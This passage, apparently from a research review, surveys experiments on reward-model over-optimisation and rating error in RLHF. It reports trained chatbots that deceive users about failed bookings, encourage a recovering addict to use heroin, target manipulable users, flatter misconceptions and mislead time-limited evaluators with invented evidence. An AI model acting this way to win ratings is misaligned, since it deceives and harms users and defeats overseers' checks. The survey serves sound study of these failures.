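Over-optimisation was milder with larger reward models. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for every size of proxy, while $b$ fell steadily as the proxy grew. The position of the peak depends exponentially on $b$, so small changes in $b$ have a large effect. With $a=1$, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from about 7 nats to about 20 and raises the gain there by roughly a third.

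More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. There was weak evidence that reward models that predict held-out comparisons equally well also hold up equally well under optimisation, regardless of whether their performance comes from model size or the amount of data.

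The size of the policy mattered less than the team expected, though they compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which is too few to establish a trend. The larger policy wrote better responses from the start and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both.

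A KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made policies stop moving away from the starting model sooner, but it did not improve their gold scores at any given KL divergence. It did raise their proxy scores, so the results looked better than they were. The team warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

They also worked out what should happen if developers stop from time to time, collect new labels on the current policy's responses and train a new reward model. Suppose the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same throughout. Each round covers $d/k$, so the rounds together give

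$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

The extra gain from using $k$ rounds instead of one is $b\,d\log k$. At the distance where the gain from a single round peaks, two rounds would multiply that gain by 1.7 and four rounds by 2.4. The formula cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds, because it would give an infinite gain.

All these results concern reward-model error alone. The gold model's labels had no noise, because the response with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred, however small the difference. The team had tried sampling the labels instead, but this gave noisier results. The labels also could not be biased, because the experiment defined quality as the gold model's score.

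One example from the paper shows how far a gold score can be from real quality. The policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which is correct. The highest-scoring answer out of 100 was about a tornado, and its gold score was much lower. The highest-scoring answer out of 30,000 was a long-winded one about potholes. It is wrong, but its gold score was higher than the sponge's, so it counts as an improvement in the experiment.

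### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct preference optimisation (DPO) over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summarisation data, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They varied how far each model could move from its starting point, and asked GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Only this final judge was simulated, since the training comparisons came from people and included their ordinary mistakes.

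Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the limit on KL was loose, models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the form that Gao's team used for best-of-n sampling, did about equally well. The results therefore support a hump-shaped curve but don't determine its exact formula.

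Model size mattered more than in Gao's experiments. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest hardly did so when trained with IPO. This is probably because the policy also serves as the reward model in these methods, so a larger policy predicts people's choices better. But among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between how accurately a model predicted those choices and how good its summaries were.

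Their explanation is that the comparisons do not constrain the policy enough. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and one rater preferred the first to the second while another preferred the second to the first. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities the policy gives these two responses. If the starting model gives them equal probability, any policy that also does so is optimal, including one that gives each of them 0.5% and puts the remaining 99% on the third response, which no one has rated. Real training starts from a sensible model and will not necessarily drift that far, but in a small artificial task all three methods did shift substantial probability to responses outside the data.

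### Adding noise to the labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, added the noise that Gao's experiments left out. They rebuilt the experiment with open models and flipped 25% of the gold model's labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate or more. With a single reward model trained on these labels, preventing over-optimisation required a KL penalty of 0.2, which was strong enough to prevent much of the possible gain as well.

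Other experiments compared noisy labels with clean ones. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a policy trained on a reward model with clean labels kept improving throughout the run, though the run may have ended before its peak. With 30% of the labels flipped, the gold score fell late in training, and the policy moved further from its starting point. On helpfulness prompts, the policy trained with clean labels won 74.3% of its comparisons, and the one trained with noisy labels won 48.7%. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that even 15% noise lowered the gold score of every training method tested.

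This seems to conflict with the theory, in which independent, normally distributed noise slows improvement but never reverses it. But here the label noise reaches the policy through a reward model, which can turn random rating errors into systematic ones. For example, a reward model fitted to wrong labels can learn to favour a phrase that happened to appear in several winning responses. It then gives a higher score wherever the phrase appears, and the policy can learn to use the phrase all the time.

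Coste and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this account. They trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. With clean labels, the models initially gave the policy's responses very similar scores. With noisy labels, the scores differed much more from the start, and the differences grew by a factor of about two and a half when the policy trained on the average score, which suggests that each model had learned different mistakes.

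*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a set of tools for simulating human feedback, provides a rare comparison with human data. Policies trained on people's preferences over-optimised strongly. Policies trained on simulated annotators' preferences did so only when the researchers made the annotators more variable. The effect was strongest with 13 different annotators plus random label noise, though it also seemed to appear with the noise alone. A simulation with one perfectly consistent rater may therefore understate over-optimisation, although noise cannot be the only cause, since Gao's proxies over-optimised without any.

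Enough data should average out random noise, and the most recent work suggests that it does. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence the policy may use, performance grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the results and still fit when the researchers added noise. Up to a constant, extra KL helps only until it reaches $\log M$. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ but improves the best achievable performance by only about 41%. The formula describes where performance levels off, but not the decline that can follow with further optimisation.

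Systematic errors are harder to simulate well than random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded ratings, compared random labels with a systematic shift in the ratings. Replacing half the labels with random ones reduced accuracy on a standard benchmark from 84.3% to 75.7%, while the shift left it between 80.8% and 84.6% at every level tested. This does not show that biased raters are safer than careless ones, because shifting ratings along a scale is different from favouring flattering or confident answers. The comparison also measured the reward models' accuracy, not what happened to a policy trained against them.

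Flipping labels at random is also unrealistic because real disagreement clusters on complex or ambiguous prompts, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out.

### Fresh labels in several rounds

In predicting the effect of repeated rounds, Gao assumed that each would work as well as the last. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled the answers, and a new proxy learned from the labels.

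Repeated rounds greatly reduced over-optimisation. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats, and it ended below its initial level. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence, however the researchers combined the data or reward models from earlier rounds. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most of the combination methods improved little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

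The best results came from training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from the original model each time, so part of the benefit came from more data. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts also did much better than in the first round, so labels on the new policy's own responses must have helped too.

Restarting the policy mattered because over-optimised policies were hard to repair. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, even though its reward models were trained on new labels. By then its responses had become so uniform that training had few alternatives to reinforce. This is a problem for Gao's formula, which assumes the policy continues from the previous round.

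New labels reduce only reward-model error, however many rounds there are.

### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) built rating error into the simulation by instructing language models to play chatbot users who could be led to rate bad answers highly. Some wanted encouragement for a harmful habit or agreement with their politics. Others asked for help with a booking and could not see that the booking system had failed. A chatbot based on Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, talked to these users. After each round, the researchers trained it to write more as it had in the highest-rated conversations and less as it had in the lowest-rated ones.

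The chatbot had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost every case. Within a few rounds, it was telling users that failed bookings had gone through and encouraging a recovering addict to take heroin before an important evening at work. These answers received higher ratings, and the chatbot was trained directly on the ratings without a reward model, so reward model error cannot explain the behaviour.

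In a further test, only 2% of users could be manipulated, and the rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot also saw notes on each user from earlier conversations, which gave clues about the user's character. It learned to give harmful answers to the 2% and to treat everyone else properly. In one pair of conversations, the same man was worried about his temper at work and at home. When the notes described him as independent, the chatbot praised him for recognising the harm and offered to look into its causes. When they described him as gullible, it told him to assert his dominance and said that his wife should be more submissive.

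Training favours treating the two groups differently because this earns more approval than treating them alike. The difference is easy to miss. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 50 conversations chosen at random has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as before training.

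The targeting depends on knowing something about the rater. In follow-up experiments where half the users were open to manipulation, the chatbot could also identify those users from slight differences in their first message, or from their reply to its first answer, though it made more mistakes in some of these set-ups. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the hired rater who will judge its response. It can then exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. The same should apply to a model that writes for a public audience, unless it can infer from the topic who is likely to rate its response.

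The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data to each round of training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking, for example by telling one who wanted a film festival pass that watching subtitled films could be tiring.

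The experiments do not show how common such users are, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad answers. They say that the resulting feedback does not represent real users in every setting, but argue that it is plausible for at least a small minority. The 2% test suggests that a small minority may be enough.

### Simulated buyers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two open 8-billion-parameter models write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who read two versions of each text and chose one. The simulated audience was not told to reward bad behaviour. The models then trained on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also learned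 to predict the audience's comments. The selection was mild, since choosing the better of two responses amounts to at most 0.19 nats.

Training with text feedback raised the models' win rates against their untrained versions by 0.5 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the task and model. GPT-4o checked the texts for five kinds of problem. The table shows the share of texts with each problem before and after this training. The last column shows the relative change when the simulated people had demographic profiles instead of biographies.

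| Problem | Model | Before | After | Relative change | Change with second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% | +6% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% | +47% |
| Populist rhetoric | Qwen | 26.69% | 29.87% | +12% | +22% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8% | +17% |
| Election disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% | +8% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% | +2% |
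| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16% | −4% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.37% | +40% | +2% |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% | +77% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% | −3% |

With the first audience, nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were told to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In a post about a bombing, a model given the same kind of training changed "at least 78" deaths to 80.

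The paper's headline figures make its results look more uniform than they are. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from the same model trained in two different ways. The election figures combine results from two models. Many of the problems were also rare to begin with. Qwen's 40% increase in misrepresentation amounts to about four more pitches out of 1,024, and its win rate in sales barely changed, so winning more customers cannot explain the increase. Only the rise in populist rhetoric was consistent and well above the variation between repeated checks for both models and both audiences.

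The experiment therefore gives good evidence that optimising for an audience can make texts worse in ways the audience did not ask for. It gives weaker evidence that any particular kind of harm will result, since Llama's posts about the news became more accurate as they became more popular.

### How far simulated people can stand in for real ones

Simulated audiences can predict real preferences quite well. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama model and one by the original, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), and the simulated buyers had chosen it 55.9% of the time. The experiment covered only one task and one model, and it tested which descriptions people preferred, not whether they noticed false claims.

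Human judges have also seen quality rise and then fall during training. In one experiment from *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, human evaluators found that a policy trained with PPO had improved after 79 steps but had become much worse by step 158, even though its reward-model score rose throughout.

Simulations are less reliable for predicting where the peak lies. Gold and proxy models often have similar architectures and training text, so they may share errors that a human rater would not make, a possibility Gao and colleagues raised. It may then be easier to train a proxy to imitate a gold model than a crowd of human raters, so over-optimisation would begin sooner with the crowd. Most of these experiments also used models far smaller than today's, and the KL divergence at the peak varies with the reward model, the amount of data and the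 training method, so a developer can expect a peak but cannot take its position from someone else's simulation.

Unlike the simulated raters, real raters can also look up a claim, remember being misled and punish it later, which El and Zou suggest might reduce the harm they found. Real raters can also choose not to rate, whereas every rater in these simulations judged whatever the researchers showed them. In a volunteer community, the people who rate a false claim may be the ones who already believe it.

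## Experiments with human judges

Stiennon and colleagues used human judges instead of a gold reward model to measure how optimisation affected summary quality. They trained a series of policies, each with a different KL penalty, against an earlier version of their Reddit reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with lower human preference.

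Modest changes to the penalty greatly changed the policy. Halving it from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the KL divergence from 3.8 nats to 19. The team also published summaries from a policy at about 250 nats, which were long, poor and full of odd mannerisms, though they still gave the rough gist of the post. The reward model was at fault, because it was supposed to predict the labellers' judgements but gave its highest scores to summaries they disliked.

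Optimising the reward model still produced better summaries than optimising ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Labellers judged the summaries that each measure ranked best out of up to 2,048 (about 6.6 nats). With ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level. ROUGE also stopped predicting labellers' preferences as the policy improved. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs of summaries from the starting model, but on only 50% of pairs from the trained policy, which is no better than chance.

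Specially constructed pairs of summaries exposed some of the reward model's mistakes, including the length bias described earlier, which led it to undervalue improvements that shortened a summary. When an improvement made the summary longer, people and the model both preferred the improved version about 89% of the time. In another test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the added question about two-thirds of the time, presumably because many other posts in the data ask for advice. The 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred it only a quarter of the time.

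Labellers also found the trained policy's summaries harder to judge. Two labellers agreed on 71% of pairs of summaries from the larger starting model but on only 60% of pairs from the policy trained from it, although the second figure has a standard error of six points. If labellers' mistakes are independent, these rates imply that each labeller was right 82% of the time for the starting model and 73% of the time for the trained policy. At the lower rate, it would take a majority vote of three labellers to match the earlier accuracy of one.

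### Labellers who favoured copying

In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, labellers favoured summaries that copied sentences from the source. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The first three sentences of the source beat the model's summaries by 55% to 45% on posts and 60% to 40% on articles.

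Copying helped keep the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the model's Reddit summaries and 30 of its news summaries, and found that 26 and 29 of them, respectively, made only statements that the original text supported. For another version, which had first learned from human-written summaries and copied much less, the counts were 11 and 20. Labellers who treated copying as a sign of accuracy were therefore usually right, but they could not judge from copying alone whether a summary covered the important points.

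A surprising preference can reflect a poor reference summary rather than a rating error. Stiennon's labellers also preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the reference summaries, so the researchers examined a sample of 143 comparisons. In 20 of these, labellers had favoured the opening sentences by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Their judgements were reasonable, since 13 of the 20 reference summaries left out a key point and ten contained information that was not in the article. The references were probably highlights from news websites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

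The Reddit results are harder to explain this way. Ziegler's labellers preferred the opening sentences of a post to its author's summary 97% of the time, whereas Stiennon's more closely supervised labellers rated such openings poorly. The two projects selected posts differently and set different length limits for summaries, so supervision may not explain the whole difference.

Agreement rates provide another clue. In the table, the sentiment task was to choose the happiest of four continuations of a story.

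| Task | Chance | Two labellers | Labeller and researcher | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, best of four (Ziegler and colleagues) | 25% | 38% | 44% | 62% |
| Reddit summaries, best of four (Ziegler and colleagues) | 25% | 46% | 38% | 61% |
| Reddit summaries, better of two (Stiennon and colleagues) | 50% | 69% | 77% | 73% |

If labellers make only independent mistakes and researchers make fewer of them, a labeller should agree with a researcher more often than with another labeller. Ziegler's labellers did so on sentiment, but on Reddit summaries they agreed more with one another, which suggests they shared a standard that the researchers did not. The evidence is weak, because the figures for labellers and researchers have a margin of five points either way, and the paper's main text assigns some of the percentages to different pairs of people. In Stiennon's project,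 labellers agreed with researchers more than with one another.

### Agreeing with users who are wrong

A false claim that suits the reader may be harder to spot than copying, which is easy to see once someone looks for it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people prefer answers that support a misconception to answers that correct it. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that waking a sleepwalker is dangerous, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability that the chatbot Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each misconception, a language model wrote one paragraph supporting it and another refuting it. Five crowd workers then chose between the two, giving 1,330 judgements.

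The workers usually preferred the refutation to the paragraph supporting the misconception, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness. At the hardest level, it scored the supporting paragraph higher for 45% of misconceptions. When the alternative was a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right", it scored the supporting paragraph higher 95% of the time, though a reader might reasonably prefer almost any explanation to a one-line reply.

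The researchers made the test difficult on purpose. They told the model to deceive people subtly, and used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 supporting paragraphs, or about 7.3 nats of selection. They did not optimise the refutations this way. The workers were not allowed to look anything up, and the researchers acknowledge that a few of the supposed misconceptions may be true. On the other hand, the workers were judging someone else's misconception, and a user who already believes it might be harder to persuade of the truth. The results are good evidence that raters can prefer a skilfully argued falsehood to the truth when they cannot check it, but little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

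Sharma and colleagues measured three forms of sycophancy: giving warmer feedback on a text when the user likes it, changing an answer to fit the user's belief, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. They used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. As the number of responses increased, biased feedback became more common and the other two forms became less common.

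Reinforcement learning gave a different pattern. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 this way, biased feedback and repeated mistakes increased. In an earlier model with 52 billion parameters, biased feedback and biased answers increased, while repeated mistakes showed no clear trend. All three behaviours were already present in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

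These mixed results are consistent with Shapira and colleagues' theory that optimisation increases agreement only where agreeing responses score higher. Agreement is one of many features that affect the score. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 23 features in 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences collected by Anthropic. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. But people also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

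Part of the problem was the reward model. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation, the same reward model selected less sycophantic responses. They also had a deceptive model write 4,096 responses to each misconception. At the hardest level, at least one response was truthful for about 75% of misconceptions, but the Claude 2 reward model chose a truthful one for only about 25%.

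### A weaker preference for agreement

Agreement is often appropriate because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. They examined three sets of human judgements: HH-RLHF; votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models; and Community Alignment, which collected judgements from people in five countries. The table compares the preferred responses with the rejected ones.

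| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found a small preference for socially sycophantic responses in four datasets.

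Much of the human judges' preference for agreeable responses was for agreement with users who were right. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14.5 percentage points when the user had made a valid factual claim, but by only 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morality or relationships. Sharma's analysis of HH-RLHF adjusted for how truthful each response was but did not separate valid user claims from invalid ones, so some of the effect it found was probably justified agreement.

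The Chatbot Arena results are more concerning. On invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable response led by 23.4 points there but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Arena voters judge responses to their own prompts, whereas the HH-RLHF workers played the part of users. The difference between these two datasets fits the conjecture that people are most biased when they rate answers to their own questions. But the datasets also differ in their topics, the models that wrote the responses and the instructions given to raters, and any of these could be responsible.

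The language model's judgements matched the researchers' on about 92% of test items. The comparison did not adjust for length or other differences between responses, so people may sometimes have preferred the more agreeable response for another reason. But even a small preference can matter under strong optimisation, as in the earlier example of a 53% preference.

### Approving wrong answers under a time limit

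An experiment can measure rating error directly if the correct answers are already known. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In the first, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People working without a time limit had established the correct answers to the reading questions, and an average of 34 tests per problem determined whether a program was correct.

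The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For reading, they tried a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and a specialised one based on people's judgements of answers and arguments. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

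People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. In the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes per question, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

Correctness barely improved on either task, but approval rose:

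| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the specialised reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

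Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes when judging the model after its training, so a few gullible evaluators could not explain the change. Carelessness is also unlikely to explain it, because the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, averaging 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests. When the team trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

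The trained reading model still invented evidence, but more convincingly. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. Its arguments also contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. On one problem, the evaluator's tests caught the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but missed the errors in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

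The study by Wen et al. would be strong evidence that RLHF can increase rating error if the training had been sound. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no support for the original claims. Wen has defended the set-up as realistic.

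The reported bugs are in the training, so the critique does not affect the observation that evaluators approved many wrong outputs. It does undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs. Even without bugs, the programming experiment would be a limited test of that claim, because its reward came from two easy tests and not from human ratings. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. One corrected experiment cannot establish how often models do so, particularly since today's models are much more capable than the ones Wen's team trained.

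### What the same raters can reveal

Suppose a reward model's average score rises by 3 points during training. The developers then show the new responses to the raters who provided the original labels, and find that their ratings, put on the same scale, have risen by 2 points. The reward model's error has therefore grown by 1 point. By asking labellers again in this way, Stiennon's team discovered that their heavily optimised policies had got worse.

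The 2-point rise in the verdicts is harder to interpret, because the scores and verdicts would be the same whether quality rose by 2 points while rating error stayed constant or quality fell by 1 point while rating error grew by 3. In Wen's programming experiment, anyone who saw only the evaluators' verdicts would have thought that the share of correct programs had risen by 14.3 percentage points.

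Repeated ratings help with random rating error, because raters who make independent mistakes disagree with one another. But if all labellers share a shortcut, such as looking for copied sentences, they will agree more often, and their agreement may be mistaken for reliability. Stiennon's researchers agreed on 65% to 80% of comparisons when they judged separately, and on about 95% after discussing them. Discussion may have corrected individual mistakes or persuaded people to share the same one, and either could explain the higher agreement rate.

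To detect a mistake that evaluators share, developers need judgements made in a different way, for example by people (possibly the same ones) who have more time or can look things up. In Wen's reading experiment, the evaluators had three minutes for each question. Comparing their judgements with the answers of people who had read without a time limit revealed their mistakes.

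## Chatbots trained on their users' reactions

Chatbot users rate answers to their own questions with no instructions, and usually without checking the answers. Meta and OpenAI have described what happened when they trained on these reactions. Meta ran a controlled experiment with heart reactions. OpenAI trained a ChatGPT update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, released it, and began withdrawing it within days.

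### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues chose hearts over other buttons partly because people who left them tended to come back. Among new users of Meta AI, those who left hearts at a rate ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, but it cannot show that earning more hearts helps a chatbot keep users. People who enjoy chatting may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

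The team also tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns from single responses instead of pairs. They took a public set of human comparisons, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it good if it had won and bad if it had lost. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the intact pairs. This result makes hearts look somewhat more reliable than they are, because every label in the test came from someone who had compared two responses, whereas most users who leave no heart have not.

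The classifier that predicted hearts started from a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and read up to ten turns of conversation. Given one message that had received a heart and one that had not, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. The researchers then tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to earn hearts. They averaged its scores for each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts and compared the averages with changes in the rate at which users gave hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.80 to 0.99 because there were only ten versions. Even a correlation of 0.80 would make the classifier a good guide to the live results.

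Han and colleagues concluded that Meta could use the score to screen new versions, but only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The classifier mostly measured positive tone and was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Its track record also came from models that had not been optimised for the score, so Meta could not tell from that record what would happen if it optimised a model that way.

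The team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model three times. Each run gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 to a safety reward model, both based on expert annotators' judgements. The runs differed only in the weight on the heart score, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Even at 0.3, the heart score made up less than a quarter of the total weight. At each of roughly 10,000 steps, the model wrote four responses per prompt and learned from the best-scoring one, with a KL penalty to limit drift.

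The researchers then randomly assigned users to one of the three models. Each model answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
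| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Follow-up questions | – | about half as many | about half as many |

The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because the zero on a Bradley–Terry scale is arbitrary. The gaps between the scores are easier to interpret. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater would prefer a typical response from the first model to one from the second about 52% of the time, and to one from the third about 56% of the time.

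Even that may overstate the loss. The helpfulness score comes from the same reward model that supplied most of the training reward, and the model trained without hearts had the most room to optimise it. Part of that model's lead could therefore come from over-optimisation rather than better answers. Fresh judgements from annotators would have shown whether it did.

The gains in hearts are also uncertain, because hearts are so rare. A million prompts produced only about 1,000 of them for the first model, so the 9.7% gain amounts to about 97 more. The paper's 95% confidence intervals are 0.7% to 18.7% for the 9.7% gain and 18.7% to 37.4% for the 28% gain. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but the team randomised by user, and one user can leave many hearts. If accounting for this doubled the margin of error, the 28% gain would still be clear, but the 9.7% gain could be due to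 chance.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

Meta's users often left a heart as they ended a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The classifier learned this association, and training then made goodbyes more common in conversations that no one was trying to end. When users typed gibberish, the model with the highest heart weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. In another case, a user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation, and the higher-scoring reply said how nice it had been to chat.

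When a user said that the day was going badly, both the original model and a heart-trained one offered sympathy and a chance to talk. The original then asked what was on the user's mind, while the heart-trained model offered a list of resources instead. The classifier scored the heart-trained model's reply higher.

This is causal Goodhart, because a farewell accompanies a satisfying conversation but doesn't cause the satisfaction. The training set-up also did little to stop the farewells. It applied the heart score to responses to everyday chat prompts, and the helpfulness and safety models to responses to separate sets of prompts. A pointless goodbye therefore lost no helpfulness points in everyday chat, where it was most likely to appear. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when a response also scores well on helpfulness.

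Goodbyes explain only a small part of the 28% rise in hearts. The word "bye" appeared in an extra 2.1% of the third model's replies. If each of those replies received hearts at twice the average rate, the total would rise by only about 2%. Farewells that do not use the word would add to this. Most of the remaining rise probably came from tone, since the heart-trained models wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Response length barely changed, so the known bias towards longer answers was not responsible.

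The average heart score from the reward model rose by 18% and 33% for the two heart-trained models, and both figures lie within the confidence intervals for the actual gains in hearts. If the reward model had merely mispredicted users' reactions, its score would have risen while live hearts stalled or fell. Users did like these models more, even though the estimated helpfulness of the answers declined. This is rating error, because users' reactions diverged from the quality of the answers. A more accurate classifier would have made training more efficient at increasing the same hearts.

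The goodbyes in reply to gibberish may be an exception. The paper does not report how often users reacted to them with a heart, but it seems unlikely that many did. The classifier may have applied a pattern it learned from real farewells to conversations where that pattern did not hold, which would be reward-model error.

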